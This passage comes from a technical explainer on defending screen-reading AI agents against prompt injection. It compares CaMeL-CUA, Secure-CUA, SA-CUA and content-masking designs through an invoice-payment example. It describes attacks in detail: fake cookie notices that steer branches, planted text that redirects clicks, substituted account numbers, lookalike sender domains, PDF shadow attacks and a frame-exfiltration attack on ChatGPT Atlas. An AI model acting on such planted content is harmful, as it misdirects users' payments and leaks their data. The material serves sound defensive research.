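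CaMeL also makes agents less useful. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks on AgentDojo, the benchmark of email, banking and other tools described earlier, but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, a less restrictive design, completed 59. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on the banking tasks. They also showed that its tracking can miss private information revealed by a branch that the program doesn't take. With CaMeL, the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens as with no defense, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

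### Why a screen is harder than a set of tools

CaMeL was designed for agents with well-defined tools. A tool call that sends an email specifies the operation and the recipient, so a policy can check both. A screen-reading agent clicks at a point, and the effect depends on what is under the cursor. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) notes that the same kind of click may land on an application's toolbar or on a button that an attacker controls. A rule that allows or forbids clicks in general can't distinguish between the two.

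A second problem is that the agent reads screenshots. An email tool returns the message as a separate value, which software can mark as untrusted, but a screenshot of the payment portal combines the portal's buttons and the supplier's text in one image, with neither labeled. If the planning model sees the whole image, the supplier can give it instructions directly, but if it sees none of it, it can't tell whether a page has loaded or an error message has appeared.

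### Writing the whole plan in advance

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) designed CaMeL-CUA (CUA stands for "computer-use agent") so that its planning model never receives screen content. The model writes one program for the whole task before the agent takes its first screenshot, so the program has to include branches for whatever the agent might find, such as a closed browser, a login page or a cookie notice.

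Each part of the program follows the same routine. The reading model first describes the screen. A second query checks whether the description matches a state the program expects, such as an open login page, and the interpreter chooses a branch based on the answer. The program then has the reading model locate a button or field, and clicks the coordinates the model returns.

CaMeL-CUA programs average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five calls and four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. Roughly half the steps in a CaMeL-CUA program are fallbacks that a given run never uses.

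Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in browsers, office software and other desktop programs. For each of three models, they took the tasks the model had completed without a defense and measured how many the protected system completed with the same model as its reader.

| Reading model | Tasks it had completed undefended | Completed on the first attempt | Completed within five attempts |
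|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

The paper's headline figure, that the system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, comes from the last cell, which counts a task as completed if any of five separately written programs succeeded. A benchmark can reset the computer between attempts, but in tasks such as sending payments, every attempt has real effects. The 28.4% figure is a better guide for such tasks.

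The reported improvement of up to 19% for small models also depends on extra attempts. UI-TARS completed 24.4% of all OSWorld tasks in one attempt without the defense and 29.0% in three attempts with it. Calculated the same way, its completion rate on the first attempt with the defense was about 22%.

Seip and colleagues tested CaMeL-CUA independently with two newer planning models. It completed three of 36 harmless OSWorld tasks with each model, while an undefended agent completed 21. None of their attacks on CaMeL-CUA succeeded. This was largely due to the fixed program, but some attacks may have failed because the agent got stuck before reaching them. On one set of attacked tasks, CaMeL-CUA completed 18.5% of what the user had asked for, compared with 95.4% for the undefended agent.

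### Steering the agent among permitted branches

An attacker who can't add steps to the program may still influence which steps the agent takes or where they lead. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Programs for web tasks usually include a step that closes cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and when the program looked for a notice to close, the reading model returned the fake one's position. The agent clicked it and landed on a website the attacker controlled, although every step it took was in the program.

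The researchers tried two redundancy checks. One compares the reading model's answer with the structure of the page, and the other has a second model examine the answer and the screenshot. The first check caught 6 of 10 attacks that used a simple advertisement. The second caught 5 of 10 attacks that used advertisements designed to defeat the first. The first check raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the second on 3. Both checks missed another attack, which altered an advertisement's pixels so that the reading model chose the wrong link and gave a plausible reason for its choice.

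CaMeL-CUA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and 6.57 times as many with the redundancy checks. A variant that called the planning model again before every action completed about as many tasks within five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens.

Foerster and colleagues rank possible harms by how many false answers the attacker needs. Sending the agent to a malicious website takes one false answer. A fraudulent transfer takes at least two that fit together, such as one for the recipient field and one for the confirmation button. The user's task must also already include a transfer. This is reassuring for an agent that mostly browses, but the accounts agent prepares payments all day. If its program copies the account number from the invoice, one false number may be enough, because the agent will find the correct field and button without the attacker's help.

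An attack can also succeed without changing which branch the program takes. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) asked CaMeL-CUA to upvote a forum post. Text planted on the page made the reading model return the position of a different post's downvote button, and the agent clicked that button in four of five runs. The program had requested the upvote button and taken its normal branch. On a payment portal, a click redirected this way could delete a payment the agent meant to save.

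### Protecting both the decision and the click

Choudhary and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, illustrate the two weaknesses with a shopkeeper who wants his agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The page also has a Title field and an advertisement. If the review contains an instruction to use the Title field instead, the agent may choose Title. Even if it chooses Description, a misleading advertisement may cause it to click inside Title.

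The first weakness calls for generation integrity, which means that untrusted content can influence the choice of action only in ways that trusted information has fixed beforehand. Using the earlier notation, with $g$ for the user's goal, $h_t$ for the agent's history and $o_t$ for what it observes, the observation splits into a trusted part $o_t^T$ and an untrusted part $o_t^U$. The requirement is

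$$\text{Generate}(g, h_t, o_t^T, o_t^U) = f_t\big(o_t^T,\, e_t(o_t^U)\big)$$

for any untrusted content an attacker might supply. The function $e_t$ determines which values may leave the untrusted part, and $f_t$ determines how the agent may use them. In Bob's case, $e_t$ extracts the text of the review, and $f_t$ inserts it into the action "type this text into the Description field". The review controls what the agent types but not where. Choudhary and colleagues call this limited permission bounded endorsement.

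The second weakness calls for grounding integrity. Grounding is the step that turns a chosen action $a_t$ into clicks and keystrokes, and these must reach the intended element $d_t$ whatever the untrusted content looks like:

$$\text{Target}\big[\text{Ground}(a_t, o_t^T, o_t^U)\big] = \text{Target}\big[\text{Ground}(a_t, o_t^T)\big] = d_t$$

CaMeL-CUA finalizes its program before reading anything untrusted, but it searches the full screen for buttons, including the part the attacker controls. The forum attack exploited this.

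### From a masked screen to a click

Secure-CUA plans one action at a time. For each action, the planning model writes a short program called an action transaction. Bob's could look like this:

```
review = query(7, "What is the exact text of this review?", str)
emit(Type("the Description field", review))
```

The system then goes from screen to click in six steps:

1. The runtime, the software that controls the whole process, covers the review and the advertisement with numbered masks. The review is region 7.
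2. The planning model receives Bob's request, the masked screen and a masked history, and writes the transaction. The runtime checks that the program uses only permitted operations. From here on, nothing in the review can change the program.
3. The runtime shows region 7 to the reading model, with the rest of the page blacked out, and adds the question. The reading model receives neither Bob's request nor the history. The runtime stores the text it returns, and the program gets only a reference to it.
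4. The interpreter runs the program, which produces one action: type the stored text into the Description field.
5. A third model, the grounding model, receives the words "the Description field" and the masked screen, and returns coordinates. It never sees the review.
6. The runtime checks that the coordinates belong to an editable field and that the page hasn't changed. It then clicks there and inserts the text.

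The runtime then masks the Description field too, because it now contains the customer's words and the planning model would otherwise read the review in the next screenshot. The planning model writes a new transaction for the next action, so it can respond to a new menu or error message. CaMeL-CUA could handle such a change only if its original program already included steps for it.

Transactions can also branch. A program can use a number or a yes-or-no answer in a condition, and it can compare stored text with a phrase the planning model wrote in advance. It can't use text from a masked region to describe what to click.

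### Results on harmless tasks

Choudhary and colleagues ran Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites. There were 100 tasks each from a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. The team ran every task with five random seeds on each of three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol), for a total of 6,000 runs. In the table, the undefended agent's tokens and time are averages over the published results for each model and site.

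| Agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 55.12% | 375,000 | 141 seconds |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 414,000 | 426 seconds |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 182,000 | 408 seconds |

On average, Secure-CUA lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points, but the effect varied too widely for a company to assume that its own model and portal will match the average. Gemini 3.8 Flash did 20.4 points better with Secure-CUA on the shop's administration pages, perhaps because masking and separate queries left the planning model with less to process. In the worst case, Claude Opus 5 did 13.4 points worse.

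Some of the 40-point gap between Secure-CUA and CaMeL-CUA comes from the choice of planning model, because CaMeL-CUA always planned with the older GPT-5 while Secure-CUA planned with the three newer models. Another difference is that CaMeL-CUA wrote one program per task and couldn't revise it.

Secure-CUA queried masked content in 19.6% of its transactions. Nearly half of those queries requested free text, such as a review, so a design that allowed only numbers and fixed options would have handled many of these tasks poorly.

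Secure-CUA's main overhead is time, since it takes about three times as long as the undefended agent. It used 10% more tokens on average, but about 50% more with GPT-5.6-Sol. If an invoice took as long as one of these tasks, 1,000 invoices a month would take about 118 hours. One machine could process them overnight and at weekends, but a clerk waiting for a single payment would notice the delay.

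None of the 6,000 runs included attacks on the pages, so the 53.55% measures usefulness. The security claim is based on a proof, with no measured attack success rate.

### What the proof assumes

The proof works by induction. If every decision has generation integrity, every click has grounding integrity and the runtime carries out nothing else, then a run of any finite length has both properties. This holds even if the attacker adapts to what the agent has already done. To show that Secure-CUA meets these conditions at each step, Choudhary and colleagues assume that:

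- the division between trusted and untrusted content is correct, so that a mask covers everything an attacker can influence;
- the user's request and the application's own controls are trustworthy;
- the runtime and interpreter work correctly, and the attacker can't tamper with them, the stored history, the browser or the operating system;
- the grounding model finds the right element on the masked screen.

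The first assumption matters most, because if the rules miss one comment box, the planning model reads whatever a stranger writes there and the proof no longer applies. The team wrote the rules by hand for these tests, from 18 for the forum to 123 for the shop's administration pages. Seip and colleagues automated the division in their own system, SA-CUA, which stopped every attack they tried but completed fewer harmless tasks than an undefended agent.

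The proof also makes the considerable assumption that grounding is accurate. Masking stops an attacker from misleading the grounding model, but the model can still confuse two similar buttons on a benign page. On a payment portal, that mistake can do as much damage as a click caused by an attacker.

A little information also gets through the masks. Each mask shows what kind of element it covers, whether the element is clickable and roughly how long its text is. An attacker can change the length of the text, but that alone probably couldn't convey an instruction to add a payee.

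Finally, the proof doesn't show that the values are true. If a customer lies in a review, Secure-CUA will still copy the false claim into the correct field.

### One transaction for the accounts agent

Suppose the payment portal displays the scanned invoice next to a payment form that shows the account number staff have on record for the supplier. In the simplest transaction, which Secure-CUA would allow, the reading model would extract the account number from the scan and the runtime would type it into the form. If the invoice came from a fraudster, the agent would enter the fraudster's account number without violating either integrity property, because the program had permitted the invoice to supply that value.

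A safer transaction leaves the recorded number in place and uses the invoice only to confirm it:

```
account = query(4, "Which account number is printed here? Digits only.", str)
if account == "2048817365":
    emit(Click("the Continue button in the payment form"))
else:
    emit(Click("the Send to clerk button in the payment form"))
```

The planning model can write the recorded number into the program because the company has classified that field as trusted. The runtime has masked the scan as region 4. It has also masked the supplier's name and payment reference, which the supplier chose.

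Now suppose the scan contains an order in Thai to add a second payee. The reading model may follow the order, but it can't add a payee. It can only return something other than the account number. The reply doesn't match, so the interpreter selects the second branch. The grounding model locates "Send to clerk" on the masked screen, the runtime checks the button and clicks it, and a person looks at the invoice. If the reading model returns no usable answer, the runtime rejects the transaction and clicks nothing.

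As long as the assumptions hold, an attacker can use the invoice, whatever its content or language, only to waste the clerk's time or to make the reading model return the recorded number. In the second case, the payment would go to the real supplier's account.

The check will also send some legitimate invoices to the clerk. For example, an Arabic invoice may print the account number in Arabic-Indic digits, and the comparison fails unless the reading model converts them. The amount still comes from the invoice, so it needs its own check, perhaps against a purchase order. The recorded account number should be labeled trusted only if it has been verified, because if someone copied it from an earlier invoice without checking, the fraudster may have supplied both numbers.

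## Establishing who wrote each part of a screen or document

Secure-CUA's protection depends on masks that cover everything an outsider can influence. A screenshot doesn't show where the masks should go, because its pixels don't record who wrote the content. On the payment portal, a supplier's payment reference and the portal's own "Continue" button can appear side by side in the same font. Secure-CUA's designers wrote labeling rules by hand for every page. A company that can't do this has to get its labels from the site's owner, the structure behind the page or, for files, a signature.

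### What counts as an outsider's text

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) calls content untrusted if the site's owner can't vouch for it, wherever it came from. Seip and colleagues use a broader test in their system, SA-CUA, where an element is untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can affect what it displays. The time on a forum post is therefore untrusted, because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it is trusted.

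This test also excludes text that could hardly contain an instruction, such as a count of open issues, but different people can apply it and get the same answer. Judging instead whether an outsider could fit an instruction into an element requires detailed knowledge of each site. For example, GitHub offers eight fixed emoji reactions, while GitLab accepts custom ones that an attacker could design.

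On the payment portal, the buttons and column headings pass the test. Supplier names, payment references and invoice amounts fail the test. A weekly total also fails, because every new invoice changes it.

### Markings from the site's owner

A site's owner usually knows which parts of a page display other people's text. In untrusted content masking, the owner marks those parts in the page's code, and software masks them much as Secure-CUA does. The planning model can query a reading model about a masked part, but the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. For tasks that need free text, the user must approve each answer.

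The marking takes little work. Nikolić and colleagues used 15 to 30 rules per site to mark GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. On ten websites built for the test, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, but cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much.

The team also measured the effect of a single labeling mistake. With no defense, 17% of the attacks they planted in GitLab succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. With correct masking none did, and with a written warning instead 8% did. When the team left one element unmasked, the issue description containing the attack, 6% succeeded. The test had only 12 attack goals, so 6% and 8% are effectively the same. With one label missing, masking no longer guaranteed protection and worked about as well as the warning.

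This masking also assumes that the owner is honest and careful. A company can ask the vendor of its payment portal for labels, but there is no common standard for them yet. Nikolić and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer the labels from the page's code, after removing the text so that it could not influence the model. Their published figures imply that the model missed about 7% of the kinds of untrusted element on Booking.com, 11% on GitLab and none on Reddit.

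### Clues in the page's structure

A web page's code is a tree of nested elements, so a button might sit inside a review, which sits inside a list of reviews. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this tree to label pages whose owners haven't marked anything. For each button, link or field, a model receives only the path from the top of the page to that element and classifies whether the user's task requires the element. An instruction planted in a review isn't on the path to the account settings, so it can't influence how they are classified.

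When outsiders' text lies on the path, Prismata works down the path one level at a time and fixes each label before revealing the next level. A heading such as "Reviews" usually comes before the reviews, and once Prismata has labeled a section as outsiders' content, nothing inside it can be given a higher level of trust.

One sample of 90,408 paths to untrusted content came from more than 2,800 websites and a collection of recorded browsing tasks. Only 1.2% of the paths contained anything an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of them (0.10% of the sample) also lacked a warning sign before the untrusted text. Language models labeled the sample, so their mistakes could affect both figures.

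Prismata reduced the success rate of three kinds of pop-up attack from an average of 85.5% to 0.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. But Prismata filters only the text version of a page, and its designers left screenshots for later work. It also doesn't try to stop attacks that stay within the user's task. For example, if the task is to enter a payment, Prismata has to leave the payment form available, so the agent can still enter a false account number.

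### Starting from a fully masked screen

Page code exists only in the browser, but the accounts agent may also use a mail program, a PDF viewer and a spreadsheet. Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA on the accessibility tree because it covers all of these programs.

The tree does not match the screen exactly. Booking.com hides its visible prices from the tree and supplies a separate copy for screen readers. On Amazon, the tree places a grid of products under a legal disclaimer, so a rule that marks the disclaimer as trusted could also mark the products as trusted. If a system shows everything except what it has labeled untrusted, each such mismatch can let an attacker's text through.

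SA-CUA instead masks all page and document content by default and unmasks only what a rule identifies as the operator's. If a rule is missing, the planning model may be unable to find a button, but no outsider's text reaches it. The browser's own controls and the menus of desktop programs stay visible because outsiders can't write there.

A language model proposes the rules in advance, once for each type of page or application:

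1. The model receives the site's name and category, and describes who runs the site and where outsiders can add content.
2. It receives the accessibility tree with every piece of text replaced by its length. From the structure alone, it proposes regions to trust, such as the navigation bar at the top.
3. It learns how many elements each rule covers and revises the rules.
4. In a final audit, it reads the real text in each trusted region and removes any rule that covers words the operator didn't write.

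A planted instruction could reach the model only during the audit, which can remove rules but can't add trust. The rules written by GPT-5.6-Luna left six pieces of outsiders' free text visible in the test set without the audit and none with it.

While the agent works, ordinary software applies the rules to each new screen. If the same words appear in both a trusted and an untrusted element, the software masks both, so an attacker can't make a phrase trusted by getting it repeated in a menu. It also blocks clicks on masked areas. If it still can't build a mask after three retries, it stops the task instead of showing the agent the screen.

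### How well the labels worked

Seip and colleagues labeled 20,744 elements by hand on 160 captured screens, from 18 web domains and 13 desktop applications. Their main measure is leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{untrusted free-text elements left visible}}{\text{all untrusted free-text elements}}$$

Free text here excludes elements such as prices and dates, which are too short to contain an instruction. The table compares SA-CUA with untrusted content masking on the 115 web screens. The same language model wrote the rules for both.

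| Model that wrote the rules | Method | Leakage | Trusted elements masked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Untrusted content masking | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Untrusted content masking | 36.7% | 4.7% |

The 44.1% miss rate applies to labels that a model inferred, not to markings that a site's owner supplied. It is also much higher than the miss rates Nikolić and colleagues found. They counted kinds of elements instead of individual elements, used a narrower definition of untrusted content, and tested a different model on three sites.

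SA-CUA's result of zero leaks is less certain than it would be if the thousands of elements tested were independent, because elements on the same site share a layout. If the 31 domains and applications were a random sample, up to about 10% of other domains and applications could still leak something. Rules also have to match the type of page. SA-CUA reuses them only on pages of the same type, where they leaked nothing. When the team applied them to other types of page on the same site, 4.8% of untrusted free text became visible. A redesign of the payment portal could expose untrusted text in a similar way if the company kept the old rules.

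### How well the agent worked

SA-CUA pairs this masking with the two-model design described in the previous section. In its threat model, the user is honest and has listed trusted websites and contacts. Attackers can write posts, comments, messages, emails and shared files, but can't take over a trusted site. SA-CUA is designed to stop outsiders from controlling the agent's actions, but it doesn't prevent the agent from disclosing confidential information.

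The attack tests used 42 tasks adapted from WASP, 65 adapted from RedTeamCUA, and 78 in which the attacker replaces a value the user needs. In the RedTeamCUA tasks, the attacker plants a claim that the agent must do something harmful, such as delete a file, before it can finish the user's request. The table gives percentages with Qwen3.8-27B as the planning model. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while completion rates are averages.

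| Tasks | Attacks that worked, undefended | Completed, undefended | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, adapted | 4.8 | 81.7 | 61.1 | 88.9 |
| RedTeamCUA, adapted | 46.2 | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| Replaced values | 43.6 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Harmless desktop tasks | – | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
| Harmless website tasks | – | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA, which matched CaMeL-CUA's security and completed more than four times as many of the users' requests on the RedTeamCUA tasks.

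The 86.2% is probably too optimistic for a new deployment. Seip and colleagues used these same attack tasks to develop SA-CUA's ways of checking values. When SA-CUA rejected a request as too vague to check, the team also automatically supplied a clearer version, which the other agents didn't receive. On the existing task collections in the last two rows, SA-CUA completed little more than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Some of those tasks require acting on information that no trusted source can confirm. In others, SA-CUA couldn't find a masked button before it ran out of turns.

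SA-CUA's planning model used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or 4.2 times after allowing for discounts on repeated input.

### Letting a value through

Hiding all outside text would prevent most office work, because the agent often needs a value that only an outsider has supplied. Endorsement is a rule-bound step that lets such a value be used in an action. Suppose a user asks for "a Python package that prints colored output to the terminal" and points the agent to a forum thread, where a post recommends a package called termcolor. SA-CUA handles the name as follows:

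1. The reading model extracts it from the post. It has to return a package name, and SA-CUA rejects free text. The planning model receives only a reference to the result.
2. A model that hasn't seen the post or the extracted name answers a separate question: which package prints colored output? Alternatively, the planning model lists up to five packages it would accept.
3. Ordinary software compares the extracted name with the expected ones, after removing trivial differences in how they are written.
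4. If they match exactly, SA-CUA marks the name as trusted and the agent can install the package. If they don't, the name stays hidden and the agent has to find another way to check it.

For a value $v$, the rule is

$$\text{endorse } v \text{ only if } \text{norm}(v) \in E(g, T)$$

where $\text{norm}$ puts equivalent spellings into one form, $g$ is the user's goal, $T$ is the trusted information, and $E$ is the set of acceptable answers. The value $v$ plays no part in producing $E$. An attacker who controls the forum post can make the comparison fail, but can't make it accept a package of the attacker's choice.

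Asking a second model "Is this the right package?" would be a weaker check, because an attacker could register a package whose name is meant to persuade the model, such as one beginning "this-is-the-right-package". Finding the name in a public index isn't always enough either. Only approved maintainers can add a package to Ubuntu's archive, but anyone can add one to PyPI, the main index for Python.

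In one test, a forum thread gave a download address with a single wrong letter in the author's name. The model recalled a different address, so the first comparison failed. SA-CUA then looked up the project on GitHub, confirmed the real address and downloaded the genuine software.

### When the value is the attack

In value substitution, the attacker only supplies a false value, such as the fraudster's account number in the earlier payment example. Because the attack contains no instructions, detectors that look for them can't catch it, and training a model to ignore planted commands doesn't prevent it.

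Restricting the reading model to short answers doesn't help, because a false account number is as short as a true one. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their design and suggest adding rules for sensitive actions or asking the user to confirm them.

One group of tests by Seip and colleagues closely resembles the accounts agent's work. The user asks the agent to collect invoices from named vendors and forward them to a colleague in accounts. The inbox also contains a false invoice from an impostor, who in some cases writes from acme-suppliers.com instead of the real acme-supplies.com. A trusted file on the computer lists the open invoices and the addresses they should come from. SA-CUA can take an address from that file and unmask only the emails sent from exactly that address. It doesn't rely on the display name, which an impostor can copy.

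SA-CUA never adopted a false value, but it often failed to finish, completing only 8% of the email tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna. The undefended agents fell for the attack in about 40% of all replaced-value tasks. Newer models can also make this mistake. In a separate set of ten difficult tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 sent a confidential sales report to an impostor in two cases, even with Anthropic's standard safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks.

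The tests provide less evidence of how much endorsement contributes by itself. When Seip and colleagues removed both endorsement and the limits on clicking but kept the masks, only 3.8% of the replaced-value attacks succeeded in a single run. Masking had hidden most of the text that made the false values persuasive. These attacks are a greater concern for an invoice agent, because its task is to read the number on the page, and a false number can succeed there without persuasive text.

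SA-CUA has an exception that a payments department should turn off. It unmasks outsiders' text that fits one of 24 strict patterns, including prices, dates and reference numbers, because such text is too limited to hold an instruction. But an amount on an invoice can do harm without containing an instruction, because the planning model could type the unmasked amount into the payment form without any check.

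In one of the harmless tasks, an agent must send $100 to a shop, using an account number from past transactions. The undefended agent completed the task. SA-CUA couldn't, because the number appeared only on an untrusted page and the test provided nothing to check it against. The importing company can check account numbers against its supplier records.

### Scans, photographs and flattened PDFs

Scans, photographs of invoices, and flattened PDFs, in which software has merged each page into one picture, have no underlying tree of elements. SA-CUA can detect that a PDF viewer is displaying a page, but the page's contents are a single untrusted region.

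OCR can divide a scanned page into a letterhead, a table and a stamp, but it identifies them by appearance, which a forger can copy. It is therefore safest to label the whole page as coming from the least trusted person who could have added anything to it. If a manager writes "OK to pay" on a paper invoice and someone scans it, the agent can't distinguish the manager's note from one the supplier wrote, so the approval has to be in the portal, where only staff can enter it.

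File-based trust labels can also be wrong for scanned documents. SA-CUA treats a file as trusted if its records show that the user created it. An invoice scanned on the office machine could pass that test, although a supplier wrote it. A company should label everything from its scanner as untrusted, whoever scanned it.

### What signatures and content credentials prove

A digital signature on a PDF lets software check which key signed the file and whether the signed content has changed since, but attackers can sometimes get around this check. PDF software can save changes by adding them to the end of a file, and *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (2025) describes several classes of attack that exploit this. In "shadow attacks", for example, an attacker hides content behind a visible layer or replaces what the reader sees, while the signature still counts as valid.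 A company that relies on signatures should display the version the supplier signed and reject files with later changes.

Many documents have no signature to check. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) notes that most certificates people exchange as PDFs are unsigned, and proposes comparing a file with genuine ones from the same issuer. PDF programs leave recognizable traces in the files they write, so an invoice is worth checking further if different software produced it than produced the supplier's last twenty. However, the supplier may have changed its software, and a scanned invoice would show only the scanner's traces.

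A content credential identifies a file's signer and contains a signed list of statements about where the file came from and how people or programs have edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the specification. According to C2PA (2024), software can embed credentials in PDFs and Office documents as well as photographs.

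A valid C2PA credential shows that its statements are intact and that the signer is on a list of known signers. C2PA is explicit that it doesn't show that the statements are true. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that software will sign whatever data it receives, including a fabricated video. Similarly, a camera could produce a valid credential for a photograph of a forged invoice.

C2PA also has weaknesses as a record of origin. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can replace a credential's timestamp without detection and can alter parts of a file that the signature doesn't cover. In one case, a researcher used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon later revoked the camera's certificate. One approved checking tool still marked the signature as valid, another marked it as invalid, and neither reported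 the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that taking a screenshot removes the credential. An agent that looks at a signed invoice on screen therefore receives only unsigned pixels. A "verified" badge in the picture proves nothing, since anyone can draw one. Ordinary software has to check the original file before the agent opens it and give the agent the result separately from the screenshot.

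| Evidence about an invoice file | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid PDF signature made with the supplier's known key | Someone with access to that key signed the content | Whether a thief used the key, and whether the account number is right |
| Valid content credential | A listed signer made these statements about the file | Whether the statements are true and complete |
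| File traces that match earlier invoices | Similar software produced the file | Whether someone edited or imitated a genuine invoice |
| No signature or credential | Nothing either way | Who made the file |

None of this evidence shows that a file is safe for an agent to read. A real supplier can sign an invoice that contains a planted instruction, perhaps copied from a customer's order without anyone noticing, so the agent should treat the text of a signed invoice as untrusted too. Signatures are more useful as a warning when one is missing. If a supplier that has always signed its invoices sends an unsigned one, a clerk should find out why.

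### Checking an invoice against the company's records

For payments, the company's own records are better evidence than anything in the file. The company can extend the account-number check from the previous section to other values, as long as it uses records that the invoice couldn't have influenced.

| Value from outside | Trusted source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's email address | Supplier record | The whole address matches, and the mail server has verified the sending domain |
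| Purchase order number | List of open orders | The order exists and belongs to this supplier |
| Account number | Verified supplier record | Every digit matches |
| Amount and currency | Purchase order and record of goods received | The currency matches, and the amount doesn't exceed what the company owes |
| Invoice number | List of earlier invoices | The company hasn't already paid it |
| Remarks and other free text | None | The planning model never sees it |

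The software should use a fixed table, rather than a model's judgment, to convert Arabic-Indic and Thai digits to a standard form before comparing them. It shouldn't accept an account number just because the format is correct, since a fraudster's account number is also correctly formatted. SA-CUA can accept a software version number based on its format when the user has left the choice open.

The choice of supplier record needs protection as well. Nikolić and colleagues describe attacks in which untrusted text makes an agent select the wrong item from a list. If the agent picked the record by the name printed on the invoice, an attacker could name a different supplier and print that supplier's genuine account number. The account number would match the record, but the money would go to the wrong company, which might be working with the attacker. The software should find the record from the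 verified sender address and then require the purchase order, the amount and the account number to belong to that same supplier. These further checks are needed because a fraudster may have taken over the supplier's mailbox.

The agent cannot verify a genuine change of bank account by comparing the new number with existing records, because that number appears only in the message that requests the change. The agent should leave the old number in place and pass the request to a clerk, who can call the supplier on a phone number already in the company's records, not the one printed on the invoice.

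## Limiting permissions and deciding whether to deploy

Checking values against the company's records won't stop a planted instruction from making the agent forward the mailbox or delete a pending payment, so the company also has to limit what the agent can do. The UK National Cyber Security Centre warns that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated because, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a language model doesn't separate commands from data.

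David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider may trick it into using powers the outsider lacks. He advises designers to consider what an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools, and to limit the damage with ordinary software. His recommendations follow a European standard for AI security, ETSI TS 104 223. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and says a language model may be the wrong choice if an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk.

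He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from an outside party, its permissions should be reduced to that party's. The importing company would let a supplier submit an invoice, but not approve a payment, edit bank details or see other suppliers' accounts. An agent that has opened the supplier's invoice should therefore be able to do little more than create a draft payment.

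### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

The network, the portal or the bank has to enforce the limit that keeps the agent on the payment portal. The system prompt can tell the agent to stay there, but a fooled model can ignore that instruction.

An agent in an employee's everyday browser can use every account the employee is logged in to. OpenAI recommends keeping the agent logged out where possible, and otherwise logging it in only to the sites the task requires. The accounts agent needs to log in to the portal, so it should have its own browser profile with no other saved logins.

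**Allowed sites.** A firewall can restrict the agent to the portal and the mail server. This keeps it away from an attacker's website, but the agent can still leak information through a permitted site, for example in an email or in a payment reference that the supplier will see.

The agent should be able to read the invoice mailbox but not send, forward or delete messages. In the portal, its account should be able to create drafts but not approve payments, add payees or change existing records.

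**Spending caps.** The portal or bank can limit each payment, each supplier's daily total and the agent's daily total. A limit on single payments isn't enough, because an attacker can split a large theft into smaller payments.

**Isolated machines.** The agent can run on a virtual machine that holds no company files and that the company resets after each invoice. Each invoice should also start a new conversation, so that an instruction from one supplier can't affect another supplier's payment. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes four zones: the agent's conversation, the AI provider's servers, each website and the wider internet. A virtual machine protects local files but doesn't control what passes between these zones, so the company still needs the other limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes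 isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### When an agent carries information between sites

Browsers normally keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, so code on an attacker's page can't read the user's bank page, even when both are open. But a browser agent may be able to read both and carry information from one to the other. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested how seven browsers with built-in or added agents handled this in January and February 2026.

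In the main attack, a malicious page displays another site inside a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarize the page. A planted instruction tells the agent to include the frame's content and type the summary into a form, which sends it to the attacker. This worked on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame extracting content from the page around it, as an advertisement might.

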